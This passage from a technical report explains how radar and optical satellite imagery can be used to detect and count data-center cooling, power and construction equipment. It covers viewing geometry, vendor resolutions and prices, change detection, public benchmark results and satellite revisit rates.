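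Foreshortening is a milder form of the same distortion. At an incidence angle of 30°, a 10 m earth bank that slopes toward the satellite at 15° looks only 5.2 m long. The pulses also can't reach a strip of ground behind a tall object. This radar shadow is h × tan i long and contains no information, unlike an optical shadow, where scattered daylight may reveal some detail.

Suppose a row of chillers, each 17 m long, stands beside a hall with a wall 20 m high. Each chiller extends away from the wall, starting 3 m from it. The table gives the effects for a bandwidth of 1,200 MHz.

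| Incidence angle | Ground resolution across the path | Layover of the wall | Shadow of the wall | Part of each chiller's top visible from behind the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.37 m | 55 m | 7 m | 14 m |
| 30° | 0.25 m | 35 m | 12 m | 10 m |
| 40° | 0.19 m | 24 m | 17 m | 5 m |
| 50° | 0.16 m | 17 m | 24 m | None |

When the satellite is on the chillers' side of the hall, the wall's echoes overlap the chillers' echoes in the image. At 30°, this layover covers the whole row of chillers and another 15 m of ground beyond it. A bare metal wall may add little, but pipes, louvers and door frames would add bright points among the chillers' own.

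When the satellite is on the other side, the hall hides part or all of the row of chillers. At the angle that gives the finest resolution in the table, the hall hides all of them.

A satellite looking parallel to the wall avoids both problems, but neighboring chillers are then hard to tell apart. At a 30° incidence angle, a chiller 2.67 m high has a layover of 4.6 m, more than the 1.8 to 4.3 m gap that Trane's guidance implies, so the echo from its upper edge lands on its neighbor in the image. Its shadow is 1.5 m long, which leaves only 0.3 m of ground unshadowed in the narrowest gap. An analyst might still count the chillers from the repeating pattern, especially if each one has a bright corner in the same place.

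Most radar satellites fly over both poles, so they usually look roughly east or west. Chillers along the north or south side of a hall should therefore be easier to count than those on the east or west side. ICEYE can turn its beam up to 45° forward or backward along the flight path, which gives a buyer some choice of viewing direction.

### What the companies sell

The sharpest commercial radar images come from ICEYE and two American companies, Umbra and Capella Space. The figures below are from ICEYE, Umbra's *Record-breaking resolution collected at the highest volumes* and *SAR imaging modes that best suit your needs*, and Capella Space's *SAR Data Products* (2025).

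| Mode | Resolution across the path | Resolution along the path | Looks | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEYE Dwell Precise | 0.23–0.36 m | Under 0.25 m | 3 | 5 × 5 km |
| ICEYE Dwell Fine | 0.43–0.73 m | Under 0.5 m | 6 | 5 × 5 km |
| ICEYE Spot Fine | 0.39–0.73 m | Under 0.5 m | 5 | 5 × 5 km |
| ICEYE Spot | 0.78–1.46 m | Under 1 m | 4 | 5 × 5 km |
| ICEYE Strip | Under 3 m | Under 3 m | 1 | 30 × 50 km |
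| Umbra Spotlight | 0.25–1 m | 0.25–1 m | 1–10 | 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 km |
| Umbra Scan | 0.5–2 m | 0.5–2 m | – | Larger areas |
| Capella Spotlight Ultra | 0.38–1.34 m | 0.25 m | 5 | 5 × 5 km |
| Capella Spotlight | 0.38–1.34 m | 0.5 m | 3 | 5 × 5 km |
| Capella Stripmap | 1.13–3.37 m | 1.2 m | 1 | 20, 50 or 100 km long |

A radar satellite's resolution along its flight path can differ greatly from its resolution across the path, and a single figure can hide this. At its steepest viewing angle, Capella's Spotlight Ultra mode can separate objects 0.25 m apart along the path, but objects across the path must be 1.34 m apart, about half the width of a chiller.

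Umbra charges $3,250 for a 25 cm image with one look, $4,900 for a 25 cm image with three looks, and $2,600 for a 50 cm image with eight looks. The 50 cm image may be the better choice for counting whole chillers, because it has much less speckle and each chiller is still about five resolution widths across.

Newer satellites have finer advertised resolutions. ICEYE US's *ICEYE launches high-performance Gen4 satellite for commercial operations* (2025) advertises a resolution of up to 16 cm. In November 2026 ICEYE announced a fifth generation, also reported in Jewett's *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* (2026). According to Fox and Lion's *ICEYE Gen5 radar satellite images down to 11 cm* (2026), only governments can get the 11 cm images, which use 1,800 MHz of bandwidth and depend on compliance with international radio rules. Other customers can get 16 cm images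 at 1,200 MHz.

The formula gives a slant resolution of 12.5 cm even at 1,200 MHz, so a ground resolution of 16 cm requires an incidence angle of about 51°. If ICEYE's 16 cm figure refers to ground resolution, the sharpest images also have the long shadows listed for the 20 m wall in the last row of the table.

### Why 25 cm radar is not like a 25 cm photograph

Radar can separate bright points that an optical image with a similar advertised resolution would merge. Radar companies advertise the distance at which two points can be told apart, while optical companies advertise the width of a pixel. ICEYE's 25 cm radar images, which have pixels 12.5 cm wide, can separate two bright points 25 cm apart. A 30 cm optical image cannot, because its ground resolved distance is at least 60 cm.

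Identifying equipment in a radar image takes more than enough resolution to separate nearby points. Much of a chiller's flat top may appear dark because it reflects radar pulses away from the satellite, and an outline clear in a photograph may break up into scattered bright spots. Those spots can change when the satellite images the chiller from a different angle, even if the chiller hasn't moved.

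The fans are especially likely to look different. On Trane's chillers they are 1.34 m apart, center to center, or about five resolution widths in a 25 cm image, so resolution alone doesn't rule out counting them. But radar may not show the fan openings as dark. If the gaps in a fan's wire guard are much narrower than the 3.1 cm wavelength, the guard reflects pulses much like a solid metal sheet. Moving blades can also blur any echo from inside. A buyer shouldn't assume that counting fans by radar works until it has been tested.

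ICEYE rates its images on a radar version of NIIRS, which uses a different list of tasks from the optical scale. Its Dwell Precise images score 7.2, while the optical quality equation gives a perfect 30 cm image 6.0. Comparing the two scores is misleading, because a radar rating of 7.2 is no evidence that an analyst could do the level 7 tasks on the optical scale. The radar rating also comes from ICEYE, which sells the images.

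The ratings are more useful for comparing ICEYE's own modes. Spot scores 5.5 with four looks at 1 m, while Dwell scores 6.4 with 12 looks at the same resolution. Spot Fine scores 6.3 with five looks at 0.5 m. Adding looks, which reduces speckle, can therefore raise the rating about as much as doubling the resolution. The gain varies, though, and a one-look version of Spot Fine scores 6.0, only 0.3 below the five-look version.

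### From a bright point to a machine

A bright point means something at that distance reflected the pulse strongly. It might be the corner of a chiller, a truck, a fence post or part of a roof. An analyst needs more evidence to call it a chiller, such as its size, its place in a regular row, a site plan or an earlier optical image.

The verdicts below assume a 25 cm image with several looks and a favorable angle. They are estimates from the machines' shapes and sizes.

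| Item | Can radar show that it is there? | Can an analyst identify and count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and steel gantries | Yes, as a dense group of very bright points and lines | Identify the yard as a probable substation; transformer counts are unreliable among the gantries |
| Backup generators | Yes | Count in a well-spaced row; hard to tell from other steel boxes |
| Air-cooled chillers | Yes | Count if the pattern repeats clearly; identify from other evidence |
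| Rooftop units | Often, but in the wrong place | Seldom identify; count only on an uncluttered roof |
| Open cable trench | Sometimes, as a thin bright or dark line | Detect the route; can't count the cables |

A substation stands out in radar images because its gantries contain hundreds of steel joints, many of them at right angles. The gantries also make the transformers harder to count. At an incidence angle of 30°, a gantry 15 m high has a layover of 26 m, so its echoes can fall across the transformers. Radar has no advantage if the substation is indoors, because the pulses don't pass through a metal roof.

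Radar shadows can help distinguish generators from chillers. At an incidence angle of 30°, a generator 5.0 m high casts a shadow 2.9 m long, compared with 1.5 m for a chiller. The difference is more than five resolution widths, but as with optical shadows, it helps only at the open end of a row.

Rooftop units are easy to misplace on a radar image. Processing usually assumes that echoes come from ground level, so at a 30° incidence angle, equipment on a 20 m roof appears about 35 m too close to the satellite. A unit 20 m behind the edge of the roof would appear about 15 m in front of the wall, in the middle of the chiller row. An analyst can check by ordering an image taken from the opposite side, in which objects on the roof would shift the other way and those on the ground would stay in nearly the same place.

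A trench is most visible when it runs parallel to the satellite's flight path. Its far wall and floor then form a corner that faces the satellite, while its near edge casts a shadow. A trench that runs across the path produces neither effect.

An analyst can't tell from coordinates alone which machine produced which point in a radar image, because ICEYE gives a location error of about 6 m and chillers may stand only 4.35 m apart. The analyst has to align the image with a recognizable feature, such as the corner of the hall, before matching it to a site plan.

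Radar works best as an update to an optical image. Suppose a clear photograph shows 40 chillers and ten empty pads in the same row. If ten matching groups of bright points later appear on those pads in radar images, an analyst can reasonably conclude that ten more chillers have arrived. Radar alone would support only the weaker claim that the yard contains 50 similar metal objects.

### Tests with buildings and vehicles

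The best-known public test of fine-resolution radar is SpaceNet 6. Shermeyer and colleagues collected radar images from an aircraft over about 120 square kilometers of Rotterdam and processed them to 0.5 m pixels. They trained a neural network to draw building outlines, using 48,000 labeled outlines. A drawn outline counted as correct if the area it shared with the true outline was at least half of the total area the two covered.

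The network's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.21 after the researchers had first trained it on optical images of the same city. With radar alone the score was 0.135, and it fell to 0.12 when they did not rotate the images to give them all the same radar viewing direction.

The network had the most trouble detecting small buildings. It found about 10% of those with an area of 100 square meters, and Shermeyer and colleagues describe smaller ones as nearly impossible to detect. A 24-fan chiller covers only about 43 square meters. For large buildings, the share detected leveled off at about half. The share also fell for buildings taller than 20 meters, probably because of layover and related distortions.

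These scores don't show that radar is several times worse than optical imagery, because SpaceNet 6's test set contains only radar images and there is no optical score for the same test. The researchers note that 0.21 is almost identical to the first score in a similar optical contest a few years earlier, and that good networks do about as badly on optical images taken from equally oblique angles. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Building Footprint Segmentation* (2021) uses the optical half of the collection but divides it into its own training and test sets, so its results can't be compared directly with the radar scores.

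The network was also a starting point for a public contest, and it had to trace buildings in a crowded port, a harder task than an analyst faces when looking at a row of identical machines on a clear pad. Still, the test is a reason not to assume that half-meter pixels are enough, since *You Only Look Twice* reported an F1 of 0.87 for cars in 60 cm optical images. That comparison is loose because finding a car is easier than tracing a building.

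*OpenEarth-OVS44* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection that uses sharper images from orbit. It pairs 1,341 aerial photographs with Umbra radar images with a resolution of 0.2 to 0.6 m. Its 44 labeled categories of object and land include shipping containers, storage tanks and chimneys, but not chillers, generators or transformers.

Annotators drew the labels on the photographs, and experts corrected the alignment between the photographs and the radar images by hand, which suggests that radar is difficult to read. Wei and colleagues report that training on the collection improved software by up to 27.6 percentage points on familiar categories over the best software without that training. This comparison measures the value of the training but does not isolate the radar images' contribution.

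The most optimistic claim comes from ICEYE US, which advertises software that detects and classifies ships, aircraft and vehicles in its radar images with more than 90% accuracy. The announcement doesn't describe the test, the number of categories or the rate of false alarms. That accuracy may not carry over to chillers and generators, which often lack the distinctive shapes and surrounding open space that ships and aircraft tend to have.

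### Following construction under cloud

Analysts can get more from radar by comparing images over time. The simplest method compares amplitude, the strength of the echoes. An empty concrete pad returns only a weak echo, so it should look much brighter in the image after a row of steel machines is installed on it.

Averaging brightness over an area can reveal a new row of chillers even in coarse images. An 85 by 17 m strip holding 20 chillers covers about 160 resolution cells in ICEYE's 3 m Strip mode. The average of 160 cells has a speckle error of about 8%, and the difference between two such averages has an error of about 11%. A new row of chillers should change the brightness by much more than 11%. The analyst would learn roughly when the row arrived, but not how many machines were in it.

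Both images should come from the same angle. Otherwise layover and bright corners will move, and the comparison will show changes where none occurred.

The second method uses phase. If nothing on the ground has moved between two passes, each resolution cell returns nearly the same mixture of small waves, including speckle. Coherence measures how similar the two mixtures are, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Digging or driving over soil rearranges the small surfaces that produce the echoes, so coherence falls even if the ground looks equally bright in both images.

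The method is extremely sensitive. If the surfaces within a cell shift at random by a typical distance s along the line to the satellite, the remaining coherence is about

exp[−½(4πs/λ)²]

At ICEYE's wavelength, random shifts of 2 mm leave 72% of the coherence and shifts of 5 mm leave 13%, so tire tracks may be enough to destroy coherence.

That sensitivity is useful for finding a cable trench. Crews disturb the soil when they dig and refill the trench, so comparing images from before and after the work could show its route even if no satellite passed while it was open. The method works best on dry, bare ground that is otherwise undisturbed, because wind moving plants and rain changing the soil both reduce coherence. On a busy campus, crews may disturb the whole site between passes. The image would then show disturbance almost everywhere, and the trench would be indistinguishable from the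 other work.

Coherence also requires the satellite to return to almost the same position. Catalyst, a supplier of image-processing software, says Umbra's satellites do this about every seven days. According to Fox and Lion, ICEYE's fifth generation will be able to pass over the same place from the same angle every day. Buyers also need "complex" images, which keep the phase that ordinary amplitude images discard. ICEYE doesn't offer them for its widest Scan modes.

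Together, the two methods can follow most stages of construction. Clearing and grading destroy coherence over a large area. A finished slab is smooth and often dark. A steel frame should be very bright because its metal beams meet at right angles. This is the hardest structural stage to recognize in 3 m and 10 m optical images. The finished roof blocks echoes from inside and appears as a darker surface with bright edges. New bright rows in the yards later suggest that crews are installing equipment.

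Free radar images can show the larger changes. *Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Multi-Temporal Urban Mapping* (2023) combines optical images with data from Sentinel-1, the European Space Agency's radar satellites, to map buildings at 60 sites around the world. Each site has about 24 monthly images, and the method must work even in months when cloud spoils the optical one. The radar images have a resolution of 20 m. Averaging all of a month's radar passes reduces speckle but blurs the timing of changes, because a roof completed on the 20th affects only the passes from the last third of the month.

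At 20 m resolution, a building the size of Abilene's Building 3 is about 11 times as wide as the smallest detail the radar can resolve, while a chiller row is less deep than that detail. An analyst could use free radar images to follow the building's construction through a cloudy season, then buy a sharper one to check whether anything stands in the yard. Identifying the new objects would usually require an optical image taken on a clear day.

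## How does the viewing angle change a count?

The pixel counts given earlier for 30 cm and 50 cm imagery assume a satellite directly overhead. But high-resolution satellites always shoot at an angle, according to Land Info's *Buying Optical Satellite Imagery*, a guide from an image dealer. At an angle, each pixel covers more ground, and tall objects hide whatever stands behind them. For chillers beside a hall, the blocked view is usually a bigger problem than the larger pixels.

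### Larger pixels

A satellite that looks sideways is farther from its target, so each pixel covers more ground. If θ is the off-nadir angle, A the altitude and R the Earth's radius (6,371 km), the incidence angle i at the target follows from

sin i = (1 + A/R) sin θ

and the slant range, the straight-line distance from satellite to target, is

R sin(i − θ)/sin θ

The WorldView-3 satellite records 31 cm pixels from an altitude of 617 km. At 30° off-nadir, the incidence angle i is 33.3° and the slant range is 724 km, or 1.17 times the altitude. The width of a pixel across the line of sight grows by the same factor, to 36 cm. Its length along the line of sight grows by that factor and a further 1/cos i, to 44 cm, because the camera views the ground at a slant.

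| Off-nadir angle | Incidence angle | Pixel size | Ground hidden behind a 20 m wall | Pixels per chiller fan, worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 31 × 31 cm | None | 4.3 |
| 10° | 11° | 32 × 32 cm | 4 m | 4.2 |
| 20° | 22° | 33 × 36 cm | 8 m | 3.7 |
| 30° | 33° | 36 × 44 cm | 13 m | 3.1 |
| 40° | 45° | 42 × 59 cm | 20 m | 2.3 |
| 45° | 51° | 46 × 73 cm | 25 m | 1.8 |

The last column uses Trane's spacing of 1.34 m between fan centers. Counting realistically requires at least three pixels per fan, so counts become unreliable just past 30°. For fans spaced 1.2 m apart, that limit is about 26°. Fans are hardest to count when their row runs along the line of sight. A row that runs across it still gets 3.7 pixels per fan at 30°, so one image may show the fans clearly on the north side of a hall and poorly on the east side.

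Sellers usually reduce the two pixel dimensions to one number. Land Info's *WorldView-3 30cm Global High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* explains that the off-nadir figure is a geometric mean, the square root of length times width. The table gives a mean of 34 cm at 20°, matching the figure the European Space Agency (ESA) lists. At 30° the mean is 40 cm. By the image quality equation, going from 31 to 40 cm lowers image quality by about a third of a NIIRS level, half the drop from 30 to 50 cm. The light also passes through about 20% more air, so haze degrades the image more.

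A single resolution figure can be misleading at extreme angles. *A unique perspective*, by WorldView-3's operator Maxar (now Vantor), shows Washington, D.C., from 1,400 km away, at about 62° off-nadir, and gives the resolution as about 70 cm. Distance alone accounts for the 70 cm, but because of the angle, each pixel must have covered at least 2 m of ground along the line of sight.

### What a wall hides

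In an optical image, the top of a wall leans away from the satellite and covers the ground behind it. The hidden strip is h tan i deep for a wall of height h, so at the same angle a 10 m hall hides a strip half as deep as the 20 m hall in the table. In a radar image, the top of the wall shifts toward the satellite instead.

Because a chiller rises above the ground, its top is visible slightly closer to a wall than the ground is. At 30°, a 20 m wall hides the ground behind it for 13 m but hides the top of a 2.67 m chiller for only 11.4 m. How much this hidden strip affects a count depends on how the owner has arranged the machines.

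Suppose the chillers lie parallel to the wall, with the first row starting 3 m from it. At 10° off-nadir, the hall hides only the nearest 0.4 m of that row from a satellite on the opposite side. At 20° it hides the whole row, and at 30° it also hides a second row if that row stands at Trane's closest recommended spacing.

If each 17 m chiller points away from the wall, the hall hides its inner half at a viewing angle of 30°. An analyst can still count the chillers because their outer ends are visible, but a count of the fans on each one would be about half the true figure, as would an estimate based on length.

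These numbers apply when the satellite looks at right angles to the wall. If it looks at 45° to the wall, the hidden strip at 30° off-nadir shrinks from 13 to 9 m, and if it looks parallel to the wall, the wall hides nothing. An off-nadir angle without a compass direction is therefore little help in judging whether a particular yard is visible.

Chillers also hide the ground between them. At 30°, each one hides 1.75 m of the ground behind it, which is nearly all of a 1.8 m gap. The tops stay just as far apart in the image, but the space between them shows the side of the next chiller instead of the concrete. If that side is as bright as the tops, the row may look continuous.

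#### Yards between halls

Equipment is harder to count in a yard with a hall on each side. An image taken across a 20 m yard at 30° shows only the far 7 m of ground, because the near hall hides the other 13 m. A second image from the opposite side shows 7 m at the other edge, so the middle 6 m appears in neither. Two opposite views cover the whole yard only if it is at least 26 m wide, twice the width of the hidden strip. A single view along the yard would avoid the problem.

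#### Parapets and screens

Many roofs have a parapet, a low wall around the edge, and some owners put screens around rooftop machines. At a viewing angle of 30°, a parapet 1.2 m high hides 0.8 m of roof, which is enough to cover a pipe but not a chiller.

Trane advises that screens rise no higher than the tops of the fans. A screen that follows this advice can't hide the fans from above at any angle, so it doesn't prevent a count. It does hide the sides of the machines, which might have helped identify them. A taller screen of 5 m would hide about 1.5 m of the nearest chiller tops at 30°.

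Rooftop equipment also appears to move between images. At a viewing angle of 30°, equipment on a 20 m roof appears 13 m from its true position, and its positions in two images taken at that angle from opposite sides differ by 26 m. Software that compares the two images could report new machines where nothing has changed.

### Sun and shadow

A building's shadow also hides a strip of ground, which is widest in winter. WorldView-3 passes at about 10:30 a.m., according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). At Abilene, the sun is then about 68° above the horizon in late June and 30° in late December. A 20 m hall casts a shadow 8 m long in June and 34 m long in December, so a chiller row on its north side could be in shade all winter. At 60° north, the latitude of Oslo, the December sun at that hour is under 5° high and the hall's shadow is about 250 m long.

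Equipment in shade, unlike equipment behind a wall, may become visible if an analyst brightens that part of the image, but noise is stronger there and may hide the fans. Snow, bare trees and long shadows also make it harder to compare images from different months, as In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that funds technology for US intelligence agencies, found in a contest to track new buildings in medium-resolution images. Software scored 0.30 for detecting change in an example at 20° latitude and 0.09 in one at 40°, though two examples can't isolate the effect of the sun.

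A low sun also makes some equipment easier to see, because it lengthens shadows. From overhead, an exhaust stack half a meter wide is one or two pixels across and easy to miss. If it rises 3 m above a flat surface and the sun is 30° above the horizon, its shadow is 5.2 m long, or 17 pixels.

#### Measuring height from an angled image

Shadow length gives height, but only if the analyst allows for lean. Kaleem, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Points, Not Pixels*, use a formula that combines the two:

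d = h(s − l)

Here d is the displacement from an object's top edge to the edge of its shadow, h is the object's height, s is the shadow's displacement per meter of height, and l is the object's lean per meter of height. d, s, and l each have a direction as well as a length.

With the sun 30° above the horizon, a generator 5.0 m high casts a shadow 8.7 m long, and in an image taken 30° off-nadir its top appears to lean 3.3 m. If the sun is behind the satellite, the lean and the shadow point the same way, so an analyst measures only 5.4 m from the generator's top to the tip of its shadow. An analyst who assumed an overhead view would then calculate a height of 3.1 m, close to that of a chiller. If the satellite faces the sun, the same mistake gives 6.9 m.

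Kaleem and colleagues measured this error on 24,987 computer-generated images of oil tanks. The tanks' roofs float on the oil, so the shadow inside the rim shows how full each tank is. When the camera was within 5° of vertical, the overhead formula was wrong by an average of 2.3% of the wall's height. Between 25° and 30°, its error rose to 14.3%, while the error of the formula that includes lean was near 1.3%.

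High sun also reduced accuracy, because short shadows magnify small errors. The target was an error within 2% of the wall's height. Estimates for 47% of tanks missed it when the sun was above 70°, compared with at most 7% when the sun was below 55°. The software also failed on some small tanks where the near wall hid most of the shadow. These results come from simulations with exact sun and camera data. Kaleem and colleagues also ran the method on 6,558 real tanks, but nobody had recorded how full those were, so they could check the estimates only for consistency.

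### When an oblique view helps

An angled view shows a building's walls. Maxar illustrates this with a nuclear reactor building whose front is visible at 26° off-nadir but not at 5°. Each meter of wall height covers about 0.6 pixels of a WorldView-3 image at 10° and 1.5 pixels at 30°. At 30°, a ventilation louver 2 m tall would be about three pixels high, which is enough to detect it but seldom enough to identify it.

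An angled view could help with Amazon's standard buildings, whose cooling Epoch AI finds harder to analyze from above, and with the stacked generators at the Walsh data center in Santa Clara. Seen from the open side at 30°, a 4.2 m high generator on the lower level would appear about six pixels tall. The satellite would have to be in the right direction, with nothing blocking its view.

An analyst can correct a count by using two images taken from opposite sides. If chillers stand east and west of a hall, the analyst counts the east row in the image taken from the east and the west row in the image taken from the west. It is safest to calculate the strip of ground that the wall hides in each image and mark it as unseen, because an analyst can easily record the strip as empty when it holds a row of chillers.

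An analyst can also use the pair to measure heights without relying on shadows. With both views at 30°, the top of a 5.0 m generator shifts 6.6 m between them, while the top of a chiller shifts 3.5 m. The 3.1 m difference is about seven pixels.

Satellites such as WorldView-3 can take both images on one pass, looking forward and then back. Because the satellite flies roughly north to south, the two images together show the yards on the north and south sides of a hall. Covering the east and west sides usually takes two passes, perhaps days apart, so at a busy site the two halves of the count may come from different stages of construction.

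Software can also benefit from several views. *Semantic Labeling of Large-Area Geographic Regions Using Multi-View and Multi-Date Satellite Images* (2020) found that training on multiple views helped a neural network outline small buildings, buildings partly under trees and buildings with highly reflective roofs.

### The Atlanta test

The main public test of viewing angle, *SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019), uses buildings. It includes 27 images of the same 665 square kilometers around Atlanta, taken at angles from 7.8° to 54° off-nadir. The WorldView-2 satellite took them all within five minutes on December 22, 2009, so the weather, the sun and the buildings hardly changed. Labelers outlined 126,747 buildings on the 7.8° image, and the researchers used those outlines for every view.

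They trained several networks on all the angles and tested them on parts of the city held back from training. They judged each predicted outline by the half-overlap rule used in SpaceNet 6, the radar test in Rotterdam. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Network and method | Up to about 25° | About 25° to 40° | 40° and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| TernausNet, outlines | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| YOLT, boxes | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
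| Mask R-CNN, outlines | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| U-Net, outlines | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Larger pixels explain little of the drop. When Weir and colleagues reduced every image to 1.67 m, the resolution of the image taken at the steepest angle, TernausNet scored 0.59, 0.41 and 0.22, almost the same as before. That result applies to whole buildings, which, unlike chiller fans, are big enough to detect at 1.67 m.

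#### Looking toward the sun

Direction mattered as well as angle. The software did worse on images that faced south, toward the low December sun, than on images that faced north at similar angles. Weir and colleagues give two explanations. Southward views show the shaded sides of buildings, and the networks had fewer of them to train on, 8 compared with 19 northward views.

In *Road Network and Travel Time Extraction from Multiple Look Angles*, Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues (2020) used the same images and found that road-extraction scores also dipped in each southward view. Every image taken at 40° or more from vertical faced north, so the most oblique views had the better light. A southward image at 50° might have scored even lower.

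#### How far the result carries over to chillers

The test probably exaggerates how much a steep viewing angle harms a simple count. A network had to place each outline at the building's base, even where the roof appeared somewhere else. Under the overlap rule, an outline of the right shape fails if it is off by more than a third of the building's width. At 54°, the roof of a house 5 m high leans about 11 m, so a network could find the house and still get no credit. The machines in a chiller row all lean by the same amount, which doesn't change their number.

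TernausNet's score fell by 0.28 at industrial sites between the lowest and highest angle groups, compared with 0.41 in dense residential areas, though the industrial score started lower, at 0.51. Van Etten and colleagues report that the score for roads fell by 65% between the most vertical view and 53°, compared with 91% for buildings in published results. They suggest that software can infer a hidden stretch of road from the roads connected to it. An analyst can similarly infer a hidden chiller from a gap in a regular row, but risks counting a machine that isn't there.

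Automated counts can fail when the viewing angle or location differs from those in the training images. A network trained only on near-vertical images scored 0.59 on such images and 0.04 on those at 40° or more. Another, trained on all angles, scored 0.68 on the most vertical Atlanta image but 0.01 in Las Vegas, where it had not been trained.

### Later results

A public contest on the Atlanta images produced better software. According to Topcoder's *The Challenge Defined*, the best entry found 90% of buildings larger than 105 square meters but only 20% of those smaller than 40 square meters. A 24-fan chiller covers about 43 square meters. Partial tree cover lowered the detection rate only slightly. For more than 80% of the buildings, the top five entries either all succeeded or all failed, so running a second program would have recovered few of the missed buildings.

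Hao, Baireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Building Segmentation for Off-Nadir Satellite Imagery*, gave their network the angle and pixel size of each image and trained it to give less weight to noisy areas. One version scored 0.78, 0.74 and 0.65 in the three angle groups, compared with 0.62, 0.43 and 0.22 for TernausNet. The improvement is partly due to the scoring method. They scored only whether each pixel was correctly identified as building or not, and they redrew the correct answers for test images above 40° to match what was visible. Their network's score fell by 17% across the angle groups, compared with 65% for TernausNet, which supports the view that much of TernausNet's loss came from misplaced outlines.

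*Learning to Extract Building Footprints from Off-Nadir Aerial Images* (2022) introduced BONAI, a collection of angled aerial images, and trained software to find the offset that lean creates between each roof and its base. *LoDEOT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) predicts that offset with an average error of 5.2 pixels on BONAI. Its average precision for footprints, at 50% overlap, is 54.6%, which is 7.6 to 16.9 points above the comparable methods tested.

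In *DragOSM* (2025), an ordinary U-Net's F1 score on angled images was 13.7% higher for roofs than for building footprints. *DragOSM* cut the gap to 0.95% by shifting outlines from existing maps into position, but a new data center may not be on those maps yet.

### Choosing an angle limit

Buyers who order a new image can set a maximum off-nadir angle. *Tasking Tips*, a help page for customers ordering from Vantor, Airbus and Planet, warns that images taken beyond 30° may have lower resolution, and that a stricter limit reduces the chance of getting an image. According to ESA, a 20° limit increases the time between WorldView-3's opportunities to photograph a site from under a day to about 4.5 days.

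Some sellers specify the satellite's elevation above the horizon instead of its off-nadir angle. Land Info treats a minimum elevation of 60° as equal to 30° off-nadir, but because the Earth is curved, 60° of elevation is about 27° off-nadir for a satellite at 617 km. An order that specifies a 60° minimum elevation is therefore slightly stricter than one that specifies 30° off-nadir.

A viewing-angle limit of 25° is reasonable for counting fans in 30 cm imagery, and 30° is enough for counting whole chillers if the yard is open to the satellite. Neither limit guarantees a view of the yard, since even at 20° a 20 m tall hall can hide a row beside it. A 30° image taken from the chillers' side of the hall is often more useful than a 20° image taken from the opposite side. Catalog records can list the direction of view as well as the angle, so an analyst can check both before buying an archive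 image.

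## How often can a site be photographed?

The American operator Vantor advertises up to 15 chances a day to photograph the same place. An analyst ordering from a smaller fleet may get only two or three good pictures of a chiller yard a month. Angle limits, competing orders and cloud account for most of the difference. Since March 2026, operators have also withheld images of an entire region.

### Orbits and chances

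Airbus's two Pléiades Neo satellites, for example, fly 620 km up, circle the Earth every 97.2 minutes and photograph a strip 14 km wide, according to *Pléiades Neo Satellite*, a page by the reseller Apollo Mapping. The Earth turns beneath them, so each satellite's successive daylight passes cross the equator about 2,700 km apart. If the two satellites could look only straight down, a site on the equator would wait about 97 days between images.

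Instead, each satellite tilts up to 30° to either side, which lets it photograph any site in a strip about 730 km wide. The table gives the average time between chances to photograph a site with either satellite, calculated from the width of that strip. The satellites' paths converge toward the poles, so they pass northern sites more often.

| Angle limit | Pixel size at the limit | Width of strip in reach | Equator | Abilene (32° N) | Oslo (60° N) |
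|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 33 cm | 450 km | 3.0 days | 2.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 30° | 39 cm | 730 km | 1.9 days | 1.6 days | 0.9 days |
| 45° | 56 cm | 1,310 km | 1.0 day | 0.9 days | 0.5 days |

The same arithmetic gives 4.6 days for WorldView-3 at 40° latitude with a 20° limit, close to the European Space Agency's figure of 4.5 days.

Airbus (2021) promised an image of anywhere on Earth daily at 30° off-nadir and twice daily at 46°. That was realistic for the four satellites it planned, since four strips 730 km wide are just enough to cover the 2,700 km between passes. But a rocket failure in December 2022 destroyed two of them, and Airbus now describes a fleet of two, which halves both rates. ESA's *About Pléiades Neo* still lists "Twice a day, anywhere" for the two satellites. At the equator, they would need to look well beyond 46° to achieve that rate. Even with four satellites,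 the twice-daily images would have had pixels of about 56 cm, too coarse for counting chiller fans.

Pléiades Neo, like most high-resolution satellites, is in a sun-synchronous orbit. Such an orbit passes near the poles and turns slowly through the year, so the satellite crosses each latitude at about the same local time, usually around 10:30 a.m. Shadows then change only with the season, which makes images easier to compare. But a site with regular morning fog may be hidden on every pass.

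Four of Vantor's six WorldView Legion satellites are in orbits inclined at 45° to the equator, according to European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024). They never fly over latitudes above 45°, and they pass over a site at varying times of day. Each passes within 30° of Abilene about once a day. Roughly half of those passes are at night, but each satellite still makes nearly twice as many daylight passes as a sun-synchronous satellite at the same altitude would.

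This advantage disappears farther north. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* gives Legion's altitude as 518 km, and Geopera's *WorldView Legion* gives its maximum tilt as 45°. At that altitude and tilt, the inclined satellites can photograph sites only up to about 50° latitude. They can't photograph data centers in Scandinavia or anywhere in Scotland, all of which is above 54°, although European Space Imaging advertises morning and evening images of deer in Scotland as a benefit of Legion.

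Vantor claims that its fleet of ten satellites has 15 chances a day to photograph a site, but it gives no viewing angle or latitude for that figure. NASA qualifies it with "depending on location", and European Space Imaging with "in some locations". If viewing angles are limited to 45°, the fleet's orbits imply an average of about seven daylight chances a day at Abilene and 11 at 40° north. With a 30° limit, Abilene gets about four, about three of them from the seven satellites that Vantor (2025) counts as able to take 30 cm-class images. Reaching 15 would take viewing angles beyond 45°, long summer days or both.

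### Why only the coarse satellites photograph everything

Pléiades Neo's camera images a strip about 48,000 pixels wide, which is 14 km at 30 cm per pixel and would be 144 km at 3 m. A 30 cm image also has 100 times as many pixels per square kilometer as a 3 m image, all of which the satellite has to store and send to the ground.

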